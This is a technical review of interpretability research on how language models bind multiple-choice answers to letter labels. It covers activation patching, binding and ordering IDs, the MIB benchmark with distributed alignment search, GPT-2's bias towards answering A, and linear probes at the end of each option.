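The paper reports this detour for Olmo and Qwen but not for Llama 3.1. In its first version, where the unusual labels were C and D in a list of two options, the older Olmo model favoured A and B until layer 30, whereas Llama 2 13B Chat promoted C and D straight away. The detour did not occur when the options were labelled 1 to 4; the scores of A to D stayed negligible throughout.

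The rise of the familiar letters has at least two possible explanations. The model might habitually represent "second" as "B", which a late layer then translates into Z. If so, B should be ahead of A, C and D whenever the second option is right. Or the model might expect one of A to D after the words "The correct answer is:", whatever the question, in which case the four letters should rise largely regardless of which option is right. The paper describes the rise of the four letters as a group, which fits both explanations. The numbered lists count somewhat against the first, because if "B" were a general code for "second", it should have appeared there too.

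### Position at layer 24, symbol at layer 29?

A footnote in the paper proposes a neat division of labour. It concerns a patch between a list labelled 1 to 4 and a list labelled A to D in which the right option has the same place in both. (The footnote and the caption disagree about which list was the source, but the reasoning works in either direction.) For example:

| | Options | Right output |
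|---|---|---|
| Source | 1. grey, 2. yellow, 3. blue, 4. pink | 2 |
| Target | A. grey, B. yellow, C. blue, D. pink | B |

If the patched state holds the symbol, the output should change from B to 2. If it holds only the list position, later layers should look up the second label in the target's list. That label is B, which the model would have output anyway, so the patch would seem to do nothing.

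The key layer in this experiment was layer 29, compared with layer 24 in the original experiment, which changed the position of the right answer but not the labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest as "one possible explanation" that layer 24 encodes the position of the right option and layer 29 encodes the token that labels it.

This explanation would account for the delay between patching and projection, since "second" has no obvious token, and it fits the late switch to Q, Z, R or X. It also matches Lieberum and colleagues' guess that the query of a correct letter head contains an item number. But it depends on layer 24 having no decisive effect in the second experiment, which could have other causes. For example, Olmo may determine the answer later for numbered lists than for lettered ones.

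The score of B at layers 24 to 28 could help decide between these two explanations. If the patched state carries "second" in a form that both lists share, B should stay well ahead of the other letters. If the state carries no answer yet, B should fall back towards them, because the patch has also removed the answer that layer 24 computed in the target.

The first version of the paper reports a result of this kind for the older Olmo model. When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched from lists labelled C and D into lists labelled A and B, the gap between A and B closed at layers 21 to 29, and the output changed abruptly to C at layer 30. If both lists had used the same position code, one of the two letters would have stayed clearly ahead. So the two sets of labels shared the code at most partly in that model, much as Chinchilla's item numbers carried over only partly to random capitals.

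The twelve prompt versions would allow a sharper test, in which both the position and the labels change. If "yellow" is first in a numbered source and second in a lettered target, the footnote's explanation predicts B for patches before layer 24, then A, the first label in the target's list, and 1 from layer 29 on. The model would not output A in between if it stored the symbol from the start, or if it selected the answer late for numbered lists.

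### Why these patches cannot detect the answer string

The results so far don't show whether the hidden state at the final token encodes the word "yellow". The source and target of every patch are versions of the same question, so patching in a hidden state that encoded only the answer's text would not have changed the output.

The experiment would miss a mechanism in which the final token encodes the answer "yellow" by layer 23, and a head at layer 24 uses that word to find the correct option and copy its position. In the target run, this head would search the target's list. The patched state would still encode "yellow", so the head would find it in first place, as it would without the patch. The output would therefore stay A for every patch before layer 24 and change to B from layer 24 on, which is what the team observed.

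A model that never represents "yellow" at the final token could produce the same results. The head at layer 24 might attend to whichever option has a high correctness signal. The patching experiment therefore shows at which layer the position or the symbol arrives at the final token, but not what was encoded there before. Determining that would require a source and a target with different right answers, as in the earlier example with the sky and the banana.

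The projections could have filled the gap, because "yellow" is a token. But Wiegreffe and colleagues plotted only the scores of the answer symbols and the highest score of any other token. Their plots show when the symbols overtake the rest of the vocabulary, but not which token led before that. If "yellow" scored highest at layer 22, the plots would show a token outscoring the letters but wouldn't identify it. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) is even more limited, because it ranks only the four option tokens against each other at each layer.

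The first version of the paper comes closer to the question, with a comparison between colour words and letters:

| Model | Colour word, no options in the prompt | Letter, two options in the prompt | Letter clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B SFT (32 layers) | from layer 22 | from layer 23 | about layer 30 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat (40 layers) | from layer 18 | from layer 23 | about layer 32 |

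The first two columns of numbers give the layer at which the token's projected probability becomes noticeable. The colour words come from runs in which the model had to output the colour, and the letters from runs in which it had to output a letter. The comparison therefore shows that letters become noticeable at later layers than colours, but not that the models first represent "yellow" and then convert it to a letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues use it for the narrower claim that an intermediate state can already project onto tokens at layers where the letters are still absent.

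Even a full projection would be less informative on HellaSwag and MMLU, where most options are phrases and several may begin with the same word.

The experiments also cover only the final token and only questions that the model gets right. Wong and colleagues later used probes at earlier tokens and concluded that models commit to an option before the prompt asks for the answer. That is consistent with the result at layer 24, where a single head delivers the answer to the final token and so must take it from an earlier one.

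### When the skill appears in training

Olmo's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, so Wiegreffe and colleagues could find when the model learned symbol binding. They tested the base model, before any instruction tuning, with three solved examples in the prompt. Its accuracy on Colors was close to chance after 80,000 of roughly 652,000 training steps and close to perfect after 100,000.

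| Training step | Accuracy on Colors |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 200,000 | 81% |
| about 652,000 (final) | 100% |

The dip at 200,000 steps suggests that the skill was not yet stable. The projections also suggest this, because at 100,000 and 200,000 steps the right letter usually had the highest logit of the four, but only by a little. The gap widened a lot over the rest of training, until the predicted letter had almost all of the probability. A checkpoint can score 97% even when its logits for the four letters barely differ, because the score depends only on which is highest.

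The final base model scored 53% on MMLU and 39% on HellaSwag. Even when it answered these harder questions correctly, the gap between the correct letter and the others was smaller and varied more than on Colors. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model hasn't learned the format or that it has learned the format but has low confidence in the answer. Results on the Colors task distinguish these two cases.

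An earlier Olmo model, version 1.7, acquired the skill between 350 billion and 1 trillion tokens of training. Its developers had made multiple-choice questions 0.01% of the training data. This evidently helped, since the first Olmo base model had no such data and reached only about 75% on the two-option Colors task by the end of its training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter successor scored only about 25% on MMLU in multiple-choice format even after a first training stage of 4 trillion tokens. Its developers suspect that the model is too small to learn efficiently from so much text.

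At 350 billion training tokens, before it learned to bind answers to letters, Olmo 1.7 answered B to 99.5% of the Colors questions with options A and B. The final checkpoint could bind answers to letters, scoring about 99% on Colors with the same labels. But when Wiegreffe and colleagues gave it the harder HellaSwag questions with the options in both orders, it chose A both times for 94% of them.

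### GPT-2 and the letter A

GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, is the clearest case of a model promoting a letter regardless of the options. Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, tested its four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on five datasets. They used only questions whose correct answer was not A, so answering A was always an error. The following table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered with A.

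| Dataset (number of options) | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (2) | 45.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Logical deduction (3) | 63.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| Greater-than (4) | 32.1 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (4) | 54.6 | 91.6 | 97.6 | 69.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 34.8 | 81.5 | 99.6 | 97.7 |

GPT-2 does well on the indirect-object task (working out which of two people receives something) and the greater-than task (working out which year could come after another) when they are written as ordinary sentences to complete. When the same tasks are written as multiple-choice questions, it mostly answers A. This bias remains when random characters or random words replace the content, especially in the two largest models, so the options' text is very unlikely to be the cause.

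To find the cause of the bias towards A, Li and Gao projected each MLP's output at the final token to logits and subtracted the right letter's logit from A's. The bias was concentrated in a few late layers, such as layer 34 of 36 in GPT-2 Large. The last one or two layers favoured the right letter, but too weakly to cancel the bias from earlier layers.

An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors that the model learned in training:

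MLP output = Σ kₙ · vₙ

The weights kₙ depend on the prompt, while the *value vectors* vₙ are the same for every prompt. In GPT-2 Large, one value vector at layer 34 contributed to the bias on all five datasets. When the team projected this vector by itself, the top tokens were "A" with and without a space, followed by tokens such as "An" and "Aires". The corresponding vector in GPT-2 Medium favoured "a", "an", "another" and "something", and one in GPT-2 Small favoured "The", "This" and "A". These tokens look more like English articles and the beginnings of sentences than like labels. GPT-2 may prefer option A at least partly because "A" is also a word that often follows a colon.

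The first option always had the label A, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether GPT-2 favours the first position or the letter. A value vector that projects onto "A", "An" and "Aires" is evidence that it favours the letter. Attention may also play a role. In GPT-2 Small, two heads at the final token attended more to the label A than to the correct label, which could reflect either the position or the letter. But swapping the attention weights on the two labels had little effect in most models, so the MLPs seem to matter more.

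Li and Gao then edited the value vectors:

v ← v − λ₁ · W_U[A] + λ₂ · W_U[right letter]

Here W_U[A] is the row of the output matrix for A, and the team set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 8. Accuracy rose to between 90% and 100% in many cases, but in the paper's notation the edit adds the correct letter. GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, reached 100% on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions. It could not have worked out whether each answer was B, C or D from the same change to one vector, so the edit must in effect have supplied the answers. The result still shows that a single vector in a late layer can control which letter the model outputs, whatever the rest of the hidden state contains. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that such a small edit is enough because the letters' logits are close together in models that are poor at the format, and a slight push reverses their order.

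*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* tested 20 newer models on three benchmarks and found that, like GPT-2, they tend to choose particular labels. It attributes this mainly to the probability a model gives label tokens such as A before it takes the options into account, and less to the option's position in the list. A high score for A in a middle layer, like the one in Qwen at layer 20, may therefore be unrelated to the content of option A.

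## List position as a variable of its own: the MIB benchmark

To explain one patching result, Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested that one layer may encode the right option's position and a later layer its symbol. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests this idea by treating list position as a variable that an experimenter can swap on its own. The variable comes from earlier research that used simpler prompts to study how a model keeps track of which things in a text belong together.

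### Binding IDs

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to link Bob to Thailand and not to France. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, which they call a *binding ID*. The hidden states at "Alice" and "France" share one tag, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" share another. When a question names Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's tag.

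They guessed that the tag is simply a vector added to the representation of the word:

state at the k-th country = vector for that country + tag k

If this is right, subtracting the average state at the first country from the average state at the second leaves the difference between the two tags, because the countries average out. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples with LLaMA 30B. They added it to the state at "France" and subtracted it from the state at "Thailand", which should swap the tags and put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Accuracy, scored against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags of the two names had the same effect. Swapping the tags of both the countries and the names restored accuracy to at least 97%, since the pairs then matched again. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

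The tag is not simply the token's location in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position encodings so that the two names swapped positions, the answers hardly changed.

They also found an exception, and it is a multiple-choice task. They gave Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, two options, then a film review, and asked for the label that fits the review:

| | First option | Second option |
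|---|---|---|
| Target | C: Negative | A: Positive |
| Source | A: Negative | C: Positive |

The words and their order are the same in both prompts, so the binding IDs should be the same too. Yet copying the hidden states at the end of the option lines from source to target was enough to switch the model's letters almost completely. Those states must therefore contain something specific to the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*, as opposed to binding through an abstract tag. Sun and colleagues found four clusters at the ends of options, which could stand for positions or for letters, and this result shows that in Tulu-13B the states there do contain the letter. But the experiment tested only one model, with two options placed before the question, and it does not show what reaches the final token.

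### Ordering IDs

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for the part of the hidden state that encodes order. Their prompts listed seven objects in seven boxes, with statements such as "The coffee is in Box Z", and ended with "Box Z contains the". They collected the hidden states at the box's letter in that last sentence and computed the directions along which these states varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction sorted the states by the box's position in the list, which they call the *ordering ID*.

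To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues shifted the state for Box Z along it in equal steps. The objects in one prompt were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. After one to six steps, the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, respectively. The answer moved down the list, but it repeated the map and skipped the coat. They explain that each list position covers a range along the direction, so equal steps can land in the same range twice or skip one.

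A box later in the list also comes later in the text, so the direction might have encoded the token's location in the text rather than the box's order in the list. Filler words at the start of the prompt, such as "I will find out that", separate the two because they move every box later in the text without changing the order. The value along the direction still correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the amount of filler. The correlation with order remained when the sentences no longer put any object in a box, so the direction seems to encode order more than binding.

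This direction works like a running count, whereas the four labels in Chinchilla formed the corners of a tetrahedron. Models may therefore store list position in more than one format. Dai and colleagues studied only the box named in the final sentence, and they did not trace how the model computes that box's position or which components use it.

### A two-step program for multiple-choice questions

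MIB is a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms and concepts inside language models. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, start from a small program, which they call a causal model:

1. position = the place of the right option in the list
2. answer = the label at that place

For the banana prompt, the position is 2 and the answer is B. The program gets the position from a lookup table and leaves out how a model works out that "yellow" is right. The program closely resembles the "Nth item" reading of Chinchilla's heads, which Mueller and colleagues cite as a precedent. They call the second variable the "answer token", by which they mean the symbol B rather than the word "yellow".

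*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this general strategy "what-then-where". Researchers first write down an algorithm and then search the network's activations for its variables, so they can only find variables they included in the algorithm.

Mueller and colleagues used an enlarged version of the Colors task, with 260 questions, and ARC-Easy, the easier part of a set of grade-school science questions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B on both and Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the colour questions only, without solved examples in the prompt. They kept only the pairs of prompts in which the model answered both correctly. This matters most for lists with random letters, where Qwen answered only 52% of the colour questions correctly and Gemma 70%.

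### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* is activation patching done twice, once on the program and once on the language model. It uses two prompts, a base and a source. In the program, the experimenter runs the source, records the value of one variable, and then runs the base with that variable fixed at the recorded value. In the language model, the experimenter does the same with the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the variable. If the program and the model then give the same output, the pair of prompts counts as a success.

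interchange intervention accuracy = pairs in which both outputs agree / all pairs

The following example is constructed and is not from MIB. It changes the earlier example with the banana and the sky so that the source has labels that the base lacks.

| | Options | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| Base (the banana question) | A. grey, B. yellow, C. blue, D. pink | B |
| Source (the sky question) | Q. yellow, Z. grey, R. pink, X. blue | X |

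If the experimenter copies the final token's hidden state from source to base, the output depends on what that state held:

| The state holds | What the later layers do with it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| the answer string, "blue" | find "blue" in the base's list | C |
| the list position, fourth | find the fourth label in the base's list | D |
| the answer symbol, X | output it | X |
| nothing that affects the answer | answer the banana question as before | B |

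An output of C would not prove that the copied state held the word "blue". If the state held the source's question but no answer, the later layers might still work out the colour of the sky from the base's options, and the output would again be C.

A question whose answer depends on the list would separate the two. Suppose the source asks which colour name comes first in the alphabet and offers Q. pink, Z. yellow, R. white and X. red. The correct answer is "pink". Transferring that string to the base would give D, the option where "pink" appears. Transferring the question would give C, because "blue" comes first alphabetically in the base's list. Transferring the position would give A, transferring the symbol would give Q, and an intervention with no effect would leave the answer as B, so all five outcomes differ.

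### What MIB's own pairs can distinguish

In the MIB experiments on position and symbol, the source always contains the same question as the base and the same right string. What changes is the place of the right option, the letters, or both. Applied to the banana prompt, whose output is B, the three kinds of source look like this:

| Source | Position predicts | Symbol predicts | String predicts |
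|---|---|---|---|
| A. grey, B. blue, C. yellow, D. pink | C | C | B |
| Q. grey, Z. yellow, R. blue, X. pink | B | Z | B |
| Q. grey, Z. blue, R. yellow, X. pink | C | R | B |

Changing only the right option's position, as in Wiegreffe and colleagues' main experiment, doesn't separate position from letter. Changing only the letters does, but a patch that transfers position should then give the same output as a patch that does nothing. The decisive pairs of prompts differ in both, because transferring position should then give a different output from either transferring the letter or doing nothing.

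If a patch transferred the answer string, the model would give the same output as if the patch had no effect, as with Wiegreffe and colleagues' patches. MIB has no variable for the answer string, and these pairs could not have revealed one.

The benchmark contains prompts in which the right colour changes, for example from pink to yellow in a question about salmon meat, but Mueller and colleagues did not use them to locate these two variables. These prompts would not have helped much. In the published example, "yellow" is not among the base prompt's options, so a state that held it would match none of them.

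*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reuses the task with different questions in the two prompts. In its example, the base prompt is about a coconut, and the right option is second among the labels X, C, P and A. In the source prompt, the right option is fourth among K, B, Q and D. If the swapped part of the state carries the position, the output should change from C to A. List position is still the only variable of interest, but pairs like this could also test for the answer's text if the source's right colour were among the base's options.

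### Distributed alignment search

To swap the position without the symbol, an experimenter has to know which directions of the hidden state to swap. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns them from examples. It works with k perpendicular directions, collected as the columns of a matrix U, and changes the base's state only along those:

new state = base state + U Uᵀ (source state − base state)

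The part of the hidden state perpendicular to the k directions keeps its value from the base run. The directions start random. For each training pair, the experimenter makes the swap, lets the model finish, and compares its output with the program's. Gradient descent then adjusts U to bring the two outputs closer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes the procedure as learning a rotation of the hidden state that maximises interchange intervention accuracy.

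Unlike a linear probe, DAS learns directions that change the model's output in the intended way, which is closer to what we want to know. But the training also rewards directions that produce the right outputs by chance, so the accuracy has to hold up on new questions.

Mueller and colleagues allowed 16 directions for the position and half the dimensions of the hidden state for the symbol, which is 2,048 directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Success with 16 directions is more impressive than success with 2,048.

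### How well position and symbol transfer

The team tried the swap after each layer, at the final token and at the label of the correct option, and kept the better result for each layer. The table gives the percentage accuracy at the best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets. "Whole state" means replacing the entire hidden state, with no learned directions.

| Questions and model | Position, DAS | Position, whole state | Symbol, DAS | Symbol, whole state |
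|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, Gemma-2 2B | 88 (76) | 74 (43) | 94 (88) | 100 (63) |
| ARC-Easy, Llama 3.1 8B | 84 (74) | 72 (47) | 99 (88) | 100 (68) |
| Colours, Gemma-2 2B | 93 (77) | 77 (44) | 97 (95) | 100 (61) |
| Colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 91 (77) | 68 (46) | 100 (94) | 100 (77) |
| Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 100 (78) | 99 (49) | 95 (86) | 99 (35) |

The perfect scores for transferring the symbol by swapping the whole state show little. After the last layer, the final token's state determines the output, so replacing it must reproduce the source's letter, which Mueller and colleagues call "logically guaranteed". The results for position are more informative, because no layer guarantees a high score for position.

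These figures average over the three kinds of pairs. For position, a swap with no effect is right only for pairs where just the letters change, and a swap that transfers only the symbol is right only for pairs where just the place changes. Either would score about 33%, so an average of 43 to 49% for the whole state isn't far above what one would get without any layer that holds the position separately.

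The same arithmetic gives a lower limit for the decisive pairs. The weakest DAS result for position is Llama's 84% on ARC-Easy. Even if the other two kinds of pairs were perfect, the decisive pairs must have reached 3 × 84 − 200 = 52%, about twice the rate of random guessing among the base's four labels. For Gemma on the colour questions, the limit is 79%. But swapping Llama's whole state on the colour questions gives only 68%, so the decisive pairs could have failed almost completely.

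Qwen is the exception. Swapping the whole state at its best layer gave the output predicted for position in 99% of cases. The state there seems to carry the position and no symbol that could override it. Because the swap involved no training, this result is hard to attribute to the search method. However, each test set had only 50 colour questions before exclusions.

### Why swapping the whole state usually fails

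In the constructed example with the banana and the sky, suppose the final token's state holds both "fourth" and X at some layer. Copying the whole state would probably produce X, since the letter is closer to the output, and the experimenter would score this as a failure for position. DAS can copy only "fourth" and leave the base's B in place. If the later layers still use the position to look up the label, the model then outputs D.

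Swapping the whole state works for position only in layers that already hold the position but not yet the symbol. This range of layers seems to be clearly defined in Qwen and less so in Llama. An average over all layers also includes the early ones, where the final token has no answer to copy, and the late ones, where the symbol has replaced the position. At the option's label, the whole state also carries information about the token's own location in the text, and copying that information disturbs the base run.

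### Which layers and tokens

An appendix to *MIB* maps the results for Gemma-2 2B by layer and token, using only the decisive pairs. DAS finds the right option's position in the list at that option's label in the middle layers, and at the final token in later layers. Mueller and colleagues take this as support for their program, in which the model first identifies the position of the right option and then looks up its label.

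The result at the final token supports the program, but the result at the label needs a different reading. In the banana prompt, B comes before "yellow", so the state at B can encode that B is the second label, but not that the second option is right, except perhaps by elimination. The experimenter knew that B was the right label and chose that token for the swap. The swap changes the label's own number, which the model evidently uses later, when it links "yellow" to a place in the list.

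Likewise, a high average for the symbol doesn't mean that the final token holds it in the early layers. DAS separates the symbol from the other information at nearly every layer, which explains the averages of 86 to 95%. In the early layers, it presumably does so at the label, where the model has just read the letter.

At the final token in Gemma, position comes at layer 24 and symbol at layer 29, an order that fits Wiegreffe and colleagues' guess about Olmo. MIB also shows that a small set of directions can carry the position across lists with different letters. Chinchilla's three dimensions did this only in part. The difference may come from the method. Lieberum and colleagues found their dimensions on A-to-D lists and tested them on random letters, while Mueller and colleagues included random letters in the training pairs, so DAS could pick out what both kinds of list share.

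### Better scores from more flexible methods

Researchers can submit new methods to MIB, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on it. One team added a small non-linear network to DAS during training. This raised the score for position in Llama on the colour questions from 91% to 94% at the best layer, and from 77% to 81% on average across layers.

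Arad and colleagues warn against reading too much into such gains. A sufficiently flexible method can learn the task itself, so it can find almost any variable in a network, even one the network doesn't have. This is less of a concern for plain DAS with 16 directions, but high accuracy still doesn't rule out that a model also uses other ways to get from the right option to its label.

### Other routes in longer lists

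Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, looked for such routes with a design in which each one predicts a different output, as in the example with the banana and the sky. Their prompts have no labels:

| | Text | Question about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | Tim | tea |
| Source | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | Ann | pie |

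They copied the final token's state from the source to the base. If that state holds the position (second), the output should be "jam". If it holds the name Ann, the model should look up Ann in the base and output "ale". If it holds a pointer to the word "pie", the output should be "pie". If the copy has no effect, the output should stay "tea".

A larger experiment used lists of 20 groups with three items each instead of four pairs. Position almost entirely determined Gemma-2 2B's output for groups at the beginning and end of the list. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the outputs, and the model relied more on names and pointers. Many of the other outputs came from neighbouring groups. Eight other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same mixture. Earlier studies with two or three groups had found that position was enough to explain the output,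 and a list of four options is much closer to those than to 20. MIB's good results for position may therefore not hold for questions with many options.

The design also gives a hint about whether the model encodes the answer's text. In a lettered list, the item the model has to output (the letter) comes before the item it would search for (the colour). Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the same order with questions like "Who loves pie?", and built a formula that predicts Gemma's outputs from the three routes. The predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the real outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the route that looks up the searched-for item lowered the similarity only to 0.94, while removing the pointer lowered it to 0.69. By analogy, the final token in a multiple-choice prompt would hold the position and perhaps a pointer to the letter, and the model would make little use of the word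 "yellow" there. The analogy is loose, because their question names the item to search for, while a model answering a multiple-choice question usually has to work it out.

Pointers also complicate the prediction for the symbol. In a further test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose a source whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the base. Copying the state from just before the model retrieves its answer did not make the model output "cod", but copying the state from one layer later did. Similarly, in the banana and sky example, if the copied state held a pointer to X, there would be no X in the base's list for it to point to. The model might then not output X, even though the state already identified that letter.

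## Probes at the end of each option, and the objection from options that come first

Patching the final token shows when information about the right option arrives there, but the model has to single out that option somewhere first. If the question comes before the list, the model could do this by encoding, at the line break that ends each option, whether that option is correct. Wong and colleagues trained probes at these line breaks and at the few tokens between the last option and the answer. The figures below come from their January 2026 preprint. They published the final version that July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and its abstract has the same conclusions.

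The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) on two tasks. The first has 2,365 ARC-Easy questions with four options. The second is a 100-question version of the Colors task with no real objects, which asks questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" A model may have stored the colour of real objects such as bananas during training, but it has to take the colour of "this object" from the prompt. Every prompt gives the question, then the options (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (".

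Before training any probes, the team plotted the hidden states at the four letters along the two directions in which they varied most. The states formed one cluster per option. When the team shuffled the letters, Llama's plot still mostly followed the order of the list, while Qwen's changed considerably. Qwen therefore seems to mix an option's position with its letter more than Llama does.

On the colour task, the clusters also split according to whether the previous option was right. For instance, the state at C differs depending on whether B was the answer. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that Chinchilla keeps a record of this kind. But the right colour is the only option that also appears in the question, so the split might only reflect the repeated word. ARC-Easy has no such simple shortcut, and there only some layers show signs of a split.

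### A score at the end of each option

For a more direct test, the team trained a linear probe on the hidden state r at each option's line break:

p(right option) = σ(w · r + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Wong and colleagues trained the probe on 90% of the ARC-Easy questions and tested it on the rest, keeping all four options of each question in the same set.

They report the AUC, which is the chance that a random right option scores higher than a random wrong one (0.5 for guessing). They also report the share of questions in which the right option scores highest of the four (25% for guessing). Both are low in the early layers, rise through the middle ones and stay high to the end. Without further training, the same probe ranked the options of the colour questions perfectly from layer 12 on in Llama and from layer 20 on in Qwen.

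The perfect transfer to the colour task is less impressive than it looks. A direction that measures how closely an option relates to the question might do fairly well on ARC-Easy, and it would score perfectly on the colour task, where the question contains the right word. Wong and colleagues sensibly trained on ARC-Easy to keep the probe from learning word overlap, but the colour task can't confirm that this worked.

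However, a model may judge an option largely by how well it fits the question. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question, "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found that one group of attention heads responds directly when "yellow" and "banana" fit together, and another responds to a mismatch. Weakening "yellow" and adding "red" in the queries of these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this.

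If models judge the options in a list in the same way, a model with a high score at "yellow" could have recognised the right option without ever forming the string "yellow" as a separate result. A search for that string at the final token might then find nothing, even though the model had judged the options correctly.

### Second place or the letter B?

Wong and colleagues also trained a four-class probe to identify the winning option once the model has read the whole list. They trained it at every layer, both at the line breaks after the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (". At the line breaks, the probe identified the winner reliably in the middle layers, but its accuracy dropped in the late layers. At the answer tokens, it did poorly until later layers, where its accuracy rose sharply. The team suggests that by the late layers the model has already moved the information to the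 answer tokens.

In training, the letters ran from A to D, so the class "B" also meant second place. To see which of the two the probe had learned, the team shuffled the letters, kept the texts of the options in order, and tested the probe without retraining it. For the banana question, such a test could look like this:

| | Options | Winner's place | Winner's symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A. grey, B. yellow, C. blue, D. pink | second | B |
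| Test | C. grey, A. yellow, D. blue, B. pink | second | A |

In the test, a probe that learned the option's position will predict "B", and a probe that learned its letter will predict "A". Since the new letters are random, a probe that always goes by position will match the letter in about a quarter of the questions, which is no better than guessing.

At the end of the list, the probe's accuracy was high in the middle layers when the team scored it against the winning option's place in the list, but collapsed at every layer when they scored it against the option's new letter. The result reversed at the answer tokens, near the output, where accuracy for the letter approached 100% in late layers and accuracy for the place collapsed. Mueller and colleagues found the same order, place before letter, across the layers of Gemma's final token. In Wong and colleagues' models, the place is available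 several tokens earlier.

They describe the first stage as choosing a winner "in content space", which claims more than the test shows. The shuffling leaves "yellow" in second position, so what they call content is the list position (or ordering ID). The probe could not have learned the answer string, because it has only four classes and each covers hundreds of questions with different answers. Detecting the string would take a different probe, such as one with a class for each colour word, trained on lists in which every colour appears in every position and with every letter.

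### Moving the states from one prompt to another

To find out whether the models use what the probes detect, the team patched hidden states from a source prompt into a target prompt, which they call the clean and the corrupted prompt. The target differs from the source in one of two ways. Applied to the banana question:

| Prompt | Options | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A. grey, B. yellow, C. blue, D. pink | B |
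| Target, symbol moved | A. grey, C. yellow, B. blue, D. pink | C |
| Target, content moved | A. grey, B. blue, C. yellow, D. pink | C |

They patched the line breaks after the two options, here "yellow" and "blue", and matched source and target in two ways. *Content-aligned* patching moves the state after "yellow" in the source to the position after "yellow" in the target. *Symbol-aligned* patching moves the state at the end of line B in the source to the end of line B in the target. Line B reads "blue" in both targets, so symbol-aligned patching puts the state from after "yellow" after "blue".

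They replaced either the whole state or only its component along the correctness probe's direction w, scaled to length one:

new state = target state + (w · source state − w · target state) w

This gives the option the score it had in the source and leaves the rest of the vector alone. The measure of success is

faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_target) / (ℓ_source − ℓ_target)

where ℓ is the logit of the source's right letter, B in the example. If that logit is 12 in the source, 4 in the target and 10 after the patch, faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. A patch with no effect scores 0, one that fully restores the logit scores 1, and a negative value means that the patch made B less likely still.

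| Model and patch | Content-aligned, symbol moved | Content-aligned, content moved | Symbol-aligned, symbol moved | Symbol-aligned, content moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probe direction | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.870 | 0.747 |
| Llama, whole state | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.937 | 0.178 |
| Qwen, probe direction | 0.047 | −0.003 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| Qwen, whole state | 0.760 | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.910 |

Wong and colleagues note that the correctness feature transfers when matched by symbol but not when matched by content. They conclude that the ends of the options hold a large amount of information about content, together with a small component coupled to the symbol. The numbers allow a simpler reading that is almost the reverse. It helps to work out what each patch should do if the patched part carries different things:

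| The patched part carries | Content-aligned, symbol moved | Content-aligned, content moved | Symbol-aligned, symbol moved | Symbol-aligned, content moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only a score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a score and the option's letter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a score and the option's place | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the patched part carries only a score, content-aligned patching replaces a high value at "yellow" with another high value, so nothing changes. Symbol-aligned patching moves the high value to "blue" and the low one to "yellow", so the model should choose "blue" and output its label, which is B in both targets. If the state also carries the letter B, the model can copy that letter from wherever the state now is. If it carries the option's position, "second", the model looks up the second label in the target's list, which is C when the symbol has moved and B when the content has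 moved.

The results for the probe direction match the first row, closely in Llama and at about half strength in Qwen. So the score affects the answer, but these results don't tie it to a symbol, because a score with no information about letters would produce the same pattern. Llama's −0.281 deviates from that pattern, perhaps because the same score has a slightly different value in second place than in third. Qwen's weaker effect could mean that its score is spread over more than one direction, a limitation that Wong and colleagues mention.

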